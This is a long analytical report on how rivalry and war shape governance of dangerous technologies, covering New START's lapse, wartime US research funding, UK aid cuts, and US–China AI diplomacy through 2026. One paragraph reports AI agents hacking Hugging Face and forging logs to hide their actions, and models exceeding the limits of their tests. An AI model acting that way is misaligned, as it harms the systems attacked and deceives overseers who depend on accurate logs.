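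**China's build-up** explains why Washington was slow to extend the limits in 2026. Isachenkov and Keaten quote the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that China had gone from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and would have over 1,000 by 2030. American officials who expected to face two large rivals found a treaty that held the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads less attractive. The build-up had nothing to do with Russia's decision to suspend the treaty. A one-year extension with Russia also did not rule out talks with China, whose own ambassador urged the United States to accept the Russian offer.

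New weapons seem to have mattered less. Russia has developed several that New START did not clearly cover, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo. It has also stationed the Oreshnik missile in Belarus. Lewis and Stein both think this deployment broke the treaty, because Russia treats the Oreshnik as intermediate-range or intercontinental as it suits. Russia has objected to American missile defences since the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START's commission was meant to handle disputes like these, but it had stopped meeting, so some of them were probably as much a result of the breakdown as a cause of it.

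American domestic politics had already nearly ended New START in early 2021. The treaty survived because Biden replaced Trump two weeks before it was due to expire. Trump had disliked it long before China's arsenal became the main argument against it. Reuters reported that he criticised it to Putin in 2017, in one of his first calls as president. A replacement treaty would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, which approved New START by 71 to 26. That gives a president a reason to prefer an informal understanding, which the next president can easily drop.

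New START's fixed end date made all this more damaging. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so by 2026 the two governments could not legally extend it again. Without an end date, its limits would have stayed legally in place after Russia's suspension until one government decided to withdraw. However, the United States withdrew from both the ABM and INF treaties, which had no end date. START I did have one, and the two governments replaced it because both wanted a successor.

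Verification and the limits ended for different reasons. The pandemic stopped the inspections, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. The limits lapsed because the treaty had reached the end of its maximum term and the US government, concerned mainly with China, did not take up Russia's offer. The end date was the easiest of these causes to foresee, since both governments had known it for five years.

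## What war does to research budgets and political attention

War makes heavy demands on governments' attention and money. New START lapsed partly because American officials were concentrating on China. War can expand research budgets, as it did in the Second World War, when the United States spent far more on research than ever before. It can also take money from other long-term work. European governments have been rearming since 2022, and in 2025 Britain decided to pay for its share by cutting overseas aid.

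### The wartime research office

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Universities relied on foundations and industry, and many academics feared that public money might restrict their freedom. On 14 June 1940, the day Paris fell, a small group of scientists told President Roosevelt that the country was unprepared for a modern war. Their leader was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body. Within two weeks Roosevelt had set up a research committee under Bush. A year later he made it part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and received its money from Congress.

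Bush's committee decided at its first meeting to pay others to do the research, a radical step at the time. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, describe how the contracts worked. OSRD took its problems from the armed forces and looked for whoever could solve them fastest. Contractors almost always started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Companies generally kept the patents on their inventions, while the government generally kept those on university inventions. In either case, the armed forces could use the invention without paying.

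The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent $6.2 million in the year to June 1941 and $167.5 million in the year to June 1945. Its spending totaled $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. According to *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), government-funded research produced almost an eighth of American patents at the wartime peak, more than five times the prewar share and nearly twice the highest share during the Cold War.

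OSRD's spending fell almost as fast as it had risen, to $17.9 million in the year to June 1946, and the agency closed in 1947. In July 1945 Bush had proposed a permanent successor, a foundation for basic research run by scientists. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia had already proposed a different one, which would answer to politicians, spread its money around the country and keep patents in public ownership. Their allies argued for five years. President Truman, who wanted to appoint the director himself, vetoed one bill in 1947. He signed the act creating the National Science Foundation (NSF) on 10 May 1950 (Truman Library, 1950). NSF gives its first budget as $225,000, about what OSRD spent every twelve hours in 1945.

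Much of OSRD's research continued through those five years under other agencies, even though OSRD itself did not survive. The Office of Naval Research took over military contracts, the new Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear work, and the Public Health Service took over the 40 or so open medical contracts. The medical contracts became the basis of the grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) now give to outside researchers. The NIH also adopted OSRD's peer review system and took on some of its staff. The main gap was a civilian agency for research with no obvious military or medical use. The NSF filled that gap in 1950, but by then the other agencies were so large that it was a minor partner.

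The NSF started late because politicians and scientists disagreed about who should control the money; war and rivalry had little to do with it. The dispute could continue because the emergency was over. Research programmes that exist because of a war may be more at risk in peacetime than during the war itself.

### Long-run effects on invention

To see whether the wartime spending had lasting effects, Gross and Sampat gathered the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and identified 3,137 patented inventions that came from them or from related projects. They then sorted American patents from 1930 to 1970 into "clusters". A cluster is one type of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they worked out the share of patents between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, which they call the OSRD rate. In simplified form, their main equation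 is:

*ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect*

The cluster and year effects work like the scientist and year effects in the study of the 1914 break. βₜ measures how far the heavily funded clusters had pulled ahead of the lightly funded ones by year *t*, compared with 1930.

The gap in patenting between clusters with more and less funding from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was steady before 1940, which suggests that OSRD did not simply pick places that were already on the rise. The gap widened during the war, narrowed when the contracts ended, and then grew through the 1950s and 1960s. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, home of the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back to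 their prewar level afterwards, but by 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat also report that doubling a cluster's OSRD rate went with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. These figures are probably slightly high, because they seem to be the coefficients read directly as percentages. In an equation with logarithms on both sides, a coefficient of 0.3 means that doubling the rate multiplies patents by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%. The equivalent for 1960 is 15%, and the overall pattern stays the same.

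Gross and Sampat conclude that the effect lasted so long because the wartime work brought together skilled people, companies and laboratories, which then attracted others. Continued military spending in the same places during the Cold War does not explain it, because the effect was similar whether the government funded few or many of a cluster's patents after the war. Neither OSRD's own contractors nor inventions that built directly on its patents account for it.

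This is good evidence that a short burst of war spending can change where and what a country invents for at least 25 years, but weaker evidence about how much invention the country gained overall. The whole effect came from the 5% of counties that were most inventive before the war, and patenting declined in clusters with little OSRD funding, so some of the growth may be work that moved from one county to another. A comparison with Britain and France suggests that it was not all relocation within the United States. In the most heavily funded fields, postwar patenting grew over 50% more at the American patent office than at the British and French ones, after allowing for general differences between the countries. Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying any of this to today's research system, which is much larger and more international.

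### The fields that gained and the fields that waited

OSRD's priorities were very different from those of peacetime inventors, as its patents show.

| Type of patent | Share of OSRD patents | Share of US patents, 1933–1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Ammunition and explosives | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear energy | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Radio antennas | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Acoustic systems, such as sonar | 3.1% | 0.1% |

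OSRD's ten largest patent categories made up about 40% of its patents but less than 3% of American patents in the late 1930s. The long-run growth in local patenting came mostly from electronics.

Medicine received only about 5% of OSRD's budget but benefited for decades. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), a summary of a paper by Gross and Sampat, reports that the newest subjects gained most. Publications in subjects that were small before the war nearly doubled by the early 1950s and were still about 60% higher in 1970. Established subjects grew during the war but by 1970 had returned to roughly their 1940 level. Some of the medical work, such as the better malaria drug chloroquine, came too late for the war but was useful afterward.

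The losers are harder to identify, because patents and papers don't record research that nobody did. James Conant, the chemist who ran OSRD's weapons research, wrote that advances in pure science "for the most part were suspended" during the war. OSRD had to use existing basic knowledge. Nuclear fission was an exception, because nobody could design a bomb without first learning which materials would sustain a chain reaction. Associations of mathematicians and biologists complained that OSRD had overlooked them, as did small businesses and western states. Kilgore warned that the money was going to a few elite universities and big companies, and that this concentration would last. Gross and Sampat think their results prove him right.

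The Office of Scientific Research and Development had divisions for rockets, explosives, submarine warfare and the decay of equipment in the tropics, but none for controlling what it invented. It authorised $18 million for fission research, most of it before the Army took over the project in 1943, but the American government did not study international control seriously until 1946. By then the war had given the government experts who understood the danger because they had helped create it. Two of them, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, sat on the Acheson committee, which commissioned the plan for an Atomic Development Authority.

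### Defence and aid in Europe since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to a lasting rise in European defence budgets. In June 2025 NATO members set a target of spending 5% of GDP on defence and related security by 2035, including 3.5% on core military needs. The previous target, set in 2014, was 2%. Governments can pay for this by borrowing, raising taxes or cutting other spending. The United States borrowed heavily to fight the Second World War, so OSRD's funding did not have to come from another programme. In 2025 Britain had strict borrowing rules and chose to cut other spending.

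On 25 February 2025 the UK prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament that defence spending would rise to 2.5% of GDP in 2027. Overseas aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, "fully funding our increased investment in defence", City AM's *Defence spending to rise to 2.5 per cent by 2027* reports. The UK government's later *Future international development spending set out in Spring Statement* also says that the aid cuts fund the defence increase. Ministers later cited Russian aggression among the reasons in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

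Starmer said that defence would get £13.4 billion more every year. The independent Institute for Fiscal Studies objected that an extra 0.2% of GDP is only about £6 billion, according to *PM’s Defence Spending announcement* (2025) by Labour CND, a campaign group that opposes nuclear weapons. The £13.4 billion probably includes growth that the defence budget would have had anyway. The £6 billion is close to the cut in aid, which DevelopmentAid's *UK to reduce aid to 0.3% of gross national income from 2027* puts at about £6.1 billion in 2027, from a budget that would otherwise have been £15.4 billion. Aid was last at or below 0.3% of national income in 1999.

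Few budget cuts have such a clear connection to great-power conflict, but several others from the same years have different causes:

- Britain had already reduced its aid target from 0.7% to 0.5% in 2021 and blamed the cost of the pandemic. ICAI's *Major shifts in UK aid spending as global development faces unprecedented challenges*, from the official aid watchdog, describes major reductions since 2020. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised to return to 0.7% when finances allowed.
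- The cost of housing refugees in Britain also comes out of the aid budget. This is partly an effect of the war, because some of the refugees are Ukrainian, but many come from elsewhere.
- The United States made much larger cuts to aid in 2025. Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers* (2025) treats them as part of a wider Western retreat from aid. The Trump administration said that the programmes did not serve American interests, and did not present the cuts as a way to pay for defence.

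War can also redirect an aid budget without shrinking it. Since the invasion, Ukraine has become the largest recipient of British aid, so other countries might have received less even if the total had stayed the same.

The headline figures don't show which long-term programmes lost money. Starmer said Britain would keep supporting several areas, including climate finance and global health. Anneliese Dodds, the development minister, resigned three days later and wrote that it would "be impossible to maintain these priorities given the depth of the cut". There is some evidence that she was right about health. In June 2025 Britain pledged £1.25 billion over five years to Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, down from £1.65 billion for the previous five years.

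Britain had promised to spend £11.6 billion on climate finance over the five years to March 2026, with just over £3.5 billion due in the last year. The Center for Global Development calculated that unless refugee costs fell, climate spending could use up the whole budget for aid that Britain gives directly to other countries. A later shortfall in climate finance could therefore result as much from refugee costs as from defence spending.

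Britain's decision of February 2025 is strong evidence that rearmament can displace spending on global health and development, but it is only suggestive about the governance of dangerous technologies. The announcement took nothing from Britain's AI Security Institute, which is not part of the aid budget. War has also imposed costs on European research, such as replacing Russia's Mars lander, but these are not evidence of a cut to safety work. Aid was easy to cut because most of its beneficiaries cannot vote in Britain. Future generations, who have the most to gain from much long-term governance, cannot vote either.

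### Limited worry and limited attention

A war might also weaken long-term governance by making people worry less about distant dangers. In the psychological idea of a "finite pool of worry", as Bosetti and Weber describe it in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so greater worry about one threat reduces worry about others. A related idea, the "finite pool of attention", is that people notice and discuss a threat less when another takes up their attention, though they may still say they are just as worried about it when asked.

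If a crisis makes voters worry less about a long-term problem, they may stop supporting policies to address it. If they only pay less attention to the problem, they still support those policies but put less pressure on politicians to act, and the policies might recover quickly once the crisis passes.

Most of the research is about climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reynolds (2021) describes a British study that found that concern about climate change did not fall, although fewer Americans had reported such concern after the 2008 financial crisis. According to *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, surveys appear to support the idea that people have limited attention rather than limited worry.

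The invasion of Ukraine gave researchers a more direct test than the pandemic did. Stefkovics (2025), in *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, points out that the security crisis in Europe could have made people less afraid of climate change or merely diverted their attention from it. *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis*, by the Canadian climate communication centre Re.Climate, finds little research on war and climate concern, and no conclusive evidence for the theory of a finite pool of worry. It cites a survey of people in Ukraine, published in November 2025, whose results challenge the theory. The survey is a demanding test because few people have more immediate things to worry about.

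Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* reports on a 2025 survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries. Asked for their top three concerns, 52% named wars and conflicts and 31% named climate change. In the countries also surveyed in 2022, the gap between the leading concern and climate change grew from 12 to 16 percentage points.

But people could choose only three concerns, so anyone who added war to the list had to leave something out. Climate change can therefore fall in the ranking even if people worry about it as much as before. The survey also cannot isolate the effect of the 2022 invasion. Its comparison starts that same year, when economic hardship was the top concern, and people who chose war in 2025 could have been thinking of Gaza or Sudan.

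Overall, the surveys support the idea that people's attention is limited more than the idea that their worry is. But the evidence on war is thin, and almost all of it is about climate change, which is unusually well known. A subject that few voters have heard of, such as the inspection of virus stocks, gets little public concern even in peacetime and depends much more on officials.

Surveys of the public reveal little about attention in parliaments and ministries, where the limits are more obvious. An hour spent debating tanks cannot be spent on vaccines, and a minister can attend only so many meetings. Still, governments can assign the work to other people, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to the issue of verification in 2022 despite the war in Ukraine.

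### The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had funded research and diplomacy on nuclear risks since the 1980s. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes MacArthur as the largest foundation left in the field. It gave just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020, and then withdrew. Its programme ended in 2024, two years into the war in Ukraine, so anyone looking only at the totals might conclude that the war had diverted the money.

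The invasion of Ukraine cannot have prompted the MacArthur Foundation to leave nuclear security funding, because the foundation decided to do so at the end of 2020, more than a year earlier, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It then spent about $30 million more on a final round of grants. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the nuclear programme was one of several "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. Other big bets closed within a few years of it, which suggests that the foundation's general strategy mattered more than anything specific to nuclear weapons.

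Rivalry between the great powers may still have contributed to the MacArthur Foundation's decision to leave. The programme aimed for a stronger and more stable nuclear regime by 2025 and an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* explains that neither the grants nor "the external landscape" offered a "line-of-sight" to these goals. US–Russian arms control was already in trouble when the foundation decided this, which probably made the goals look less achievable. But a funder with more modest goals, or no deadline, could have seen the same conditions as a reason to stay.

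The closing evaluation drew on interviews with 68 people, many of whom had received grants and so had reason to regret the decision. Nearly half of the ten core organisations that the foundation supported in its last years had found some replacement funding, but most of the ten worried about sustaining their work. Some women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly for lack of money. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimated that the field would be short by about $5 million a year, even after counting new donors. Britain's aid cut is more than a thousand times larger than that shortfall, but Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets* reports that nuclear work suffered more than the foundation's other closing programmes because it had so few funders.

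The invasion seems to have increased interest in nuclear issues. The evaluation found that some officials and members of the public were more willing to discuss nuclear deterrence, partly because of rising international tension, and that acceptance of nuclear power had grown. But the organisations best placed to use that interest were losing their largest private funder for reasons that predated the war.

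## Artificial intelligence governance under US–China rivalry

Artificial intelligence (AI) has had plenty of money and attention since 2023, unlike research on nuclear risks. But the United States and China, which build the most capable models, share very few institutions for governing AI. Although the two rivals are not at war, their governments went more than two years without official talks devoted to AI. During that time, models became able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in software.

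| Date | Step | What it commits anyone to | Staff | Has it met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Nothing binding | None | Further summits followed |
| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | Nothing | Officials from both governments | Once |
| Nov 2024 | US–China statement on nuclear weapons use | A political promise | None | No meetings planned |
| Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Nothing; both only advise | 40 experts on the panel | Panel at work; first dialogue scheduled for July 2026 |
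| Sept 2026 | US–China AI dialogue | Nothing beyond further talks | Led by the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier | 20 September 2026 |
| Sept 2026 | US–China incident channel | A promise to set one up | Not announced | No sign yet that it is working |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | A spoken promise, by the American account | None | Leaders met on 19 November |
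| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | Voluntary promises | None announced | No schedule announced |

### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China did not sign the same statement at either of the next two summits. China stayed out of the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, and in Paris in February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that China signed.

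Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold bilateral talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) describes the meeting as the first official bilateral dialogue on AI, with modest results. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes these results to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts led by two senior officials, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into trade and politics. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (Geopolitechs), the Chinese government saw such talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while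 the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

At a summit in Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. That makes the promise durable in one way, since neither side kept it as a favour to the other. But there is no verification, and it is hard to see what an inspector could look for, because a government could connect new software to its command system without outsiders noticing.

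### The safety institutes and the United Nations

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test AI models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers told it to focus on crime and national security and not to work on bias or free speech. That June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included assessing rivals' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that might burden American companies.

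CAISI kept testing models, so this was more a change of purpose than an interruption. It has no power to license or block a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that CAISI relies on voluntary arrangements with companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but has more expertise in testing the most capable models than any other part of the US government.

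CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. Rivalry with China may nevertheless have helped the centre survive, because the administration disliked talk of "safety" but still wanted to know how good Chinese models were.

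China has no close equivalent. Its AI Safety and Development Association, unveiled in February 2025, is a network of universities and institutes that does no testing itself, though several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which would complicate its participation in any talks. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where power lies mostly with agencies that cannot test models rather than with the people who can.

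The United Nations has the widest membership but no authority over models either. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against the panel's appointments in February 2026. That September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The panel went ahead without American support, and its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addressed the Security Council the same week.

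In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Its promoters present it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Rivalry has therefore already produced at least one new intergovernmental body, though the United States has not joined it.

### Twenty-eight months without official talks

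The two governments held no official talks devoted to AI between their Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024 and 20 September 2026. Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* at the start of September 2026 that the Geneva meeting had been the last. The American record matches this account. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the coming meeting as the first official one exclusively about AI since Trump returned to office.

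AI came up at other meetings in those 28 months. The leaders discussed it in Lima and again in Beijing in May 2026, and the two countries' science officials met at a G20 event shortly before the September talks. Unofficial contacts also continued. *The Beijing Brief* (Brookings, 2026) describes a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run for seven years, on a basis "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The unofficial contacts kept some people acquainted, but the participants could not commit either government to anything.

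The change of US administration seems to explain much of the gap. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a participant in the handover who urged Trump's team to pick up the dialogue but found the team not "particularly interested". Asia Society adds that the Geneva channel was easy to lose because it was run by diplomats and White House staff, who leave with a president, rather than by an agency with its own experts.

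Models advanced a great deal in the meantime. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation, the day before the Geneva meeting. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed how long skilled people need for various software tasks and checked which tasks AI could finish. The length of task that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double four times in 28 months, a sixteenfold increase, and there were signs that the pace had quickened in 2024.

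On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide their actions. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists further cases of models going beyond the limits of their tests, including Google's Gemini and Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them in its defence, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

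It is unknown whether talks would have prevented any of this. The Geneva meeting had produced no rules that a laboratory could have followed. More clearly, officials lost two years in which they could have agreed on what counts as an incident and whom to call when one occurs. Both questions were still open at the end of 2026.

### The incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, a few days before a summit in Washington. China's commerce ministry said they had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI thus entered official relations through the trade talks, with the Treasury secretary leading the American side.

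After the summit, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that there was no formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

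The channel can be compared with the nuclear hotline of 1963, which opened within about ten weeks of the agreement to build it. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that the governments did not say which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each would tell the other. Eight weeks later, they still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

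A line is also useful only if someone is willing to answer it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also note that the plan leaves out private companies. This is a bigger problem for AI than it was for missiles, because a company may know about an incident well before its government does. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told them that the channel could work without trust because both countries have something to lose if one mistakes a malfunction for an attack.

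### Shenzhen and the Paris Call

In November Bessent expected the next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue and include an exchange of methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks the governments had promised for that month.

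Bessent announced the main result afterwards, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military agreement. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

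If Bessent's account is right, the promise is broader than the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" and "involved" are open to wide interpretation, since even a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in an afternoon is involved in some sense.

Ten days before Shenzhen, France had gathered signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security from six countries and ten companies, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies' signatures may matter more than the governments', since the companies would have to send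 the alerts.

### Rivalry inside each country

Rivalry also affects what governments do at home. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to slow Chinese progress and keep the chips from China's armed forces. The restrictions have changed several times since. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia. Bessent said in November 2026 that this was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own.

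In June 2026 the US government briefly applied export controls to models as well, and Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

These restrictions make joint safety work harder. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, and that people in Washington easily hear this as an attempt to get American technology. Americans see some basis for this suspicion. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of training their models on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

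Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the United States tightened its chip controls shortly before the Shenzhen summit, but the leaders still met. This one case suggests that export controls don't necessarily prevent talks, though they may still limit what the talks achieve.

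In the United States, the most common objection to AI regulation is that it would let China take the lead. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The government's June order set up voluntary reviews of the most capable models before release, with up to 30 days of early access for government testers. Asia Society explains that even this looked to some people like the start of a licensing system, a worry that competition with China makes stronger.

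China complicates this argument. Its internet regulator requires developers to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment, yet Chinese models have come close to American ones. The comparison is imperfect because much of that regulation exists to control information, and a chatbot's political answers are easier to police than its ability to design a weapon. Beijing also makes a version of the race argument, objecting to safety measures that could stop it from catching up.

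In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used security arguments against the company's own limits on how its AI is used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

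Rivalry with China is only part of the background to this case, since any defence ministry might resent a supplier's conditions. The case matters for governance because a developer's contract terms were one of the few existing limits on military AI. Two months after the appeals ruling, Bessent presented human involvement in major military decisions as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. A government can, without contradiction, promise a rival that humans will approve major operations while still not wanting a private company to enforce that promise.

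### Does a lead make anyone safer?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that giving up regulation to win the AI race weakens the security it is supposed to protect. Abiri identifies three false promises in the argument for doing so.

Abiri disputes the idea that giving up AI safeguards would bring a country a lasting lead, faster innovation or greater national security. Abiri cites figures in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up permanent safeguards for an advantage that lasts months. On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, as environmental standards helped to create a market for electric cars. On security, Abiri argues that racing without safeguards leaves both countries more exposed. Abiri expects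 rivals to get better tools for information warfare, then small groups to get help with biological weapons, and eventually somebody to deploy systems that nobody can control.

The point about misuse is the most persuasive, because a terrorist can use a model from either country and neither government gains from that. The claim about innovation depends on which rules are meant. If Chinese companies narrowed the gap partly by distilling American models, as US officials allege, better security might make a lead last longer. The gap on one performance measure can also narrow while the gap in chips or unreleased models stays wide.

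The strongest argument for keeping a lead is also about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a two-year lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment, but that a two-month lead would be too short to allow it. Another argument concerns who ends up in control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a September 2026 essay of "grave danger" to the world from a Chinese lead, though he called for a slowdown in the same essay. Bessent makes the more immediate argument that staying ahead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

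A simple model helps show where the two sides disagree. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes teams racing to build a powerful AI, where taking more care slows a team down. In the two-team case, *s* is the leader's level of care, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe, and *d* is the leader's head start. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and the other team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

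The team behind can win only by cutting its own care to just under *s* − *d*. That is worth doing if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the value of letting the leader win. Rearranged, the condition is *s* > *d*/*e*. The most careful the leader can be without provoking the other team to cut corners is therefore:

*s = d / e* (up to a maximum of 1)

If the head start is 0.2 and each side considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster (enmity *e* = 1), the leader's care level can be at most 0.2. Either doubling the head start or halving the enmity raises this limit to 0.4.

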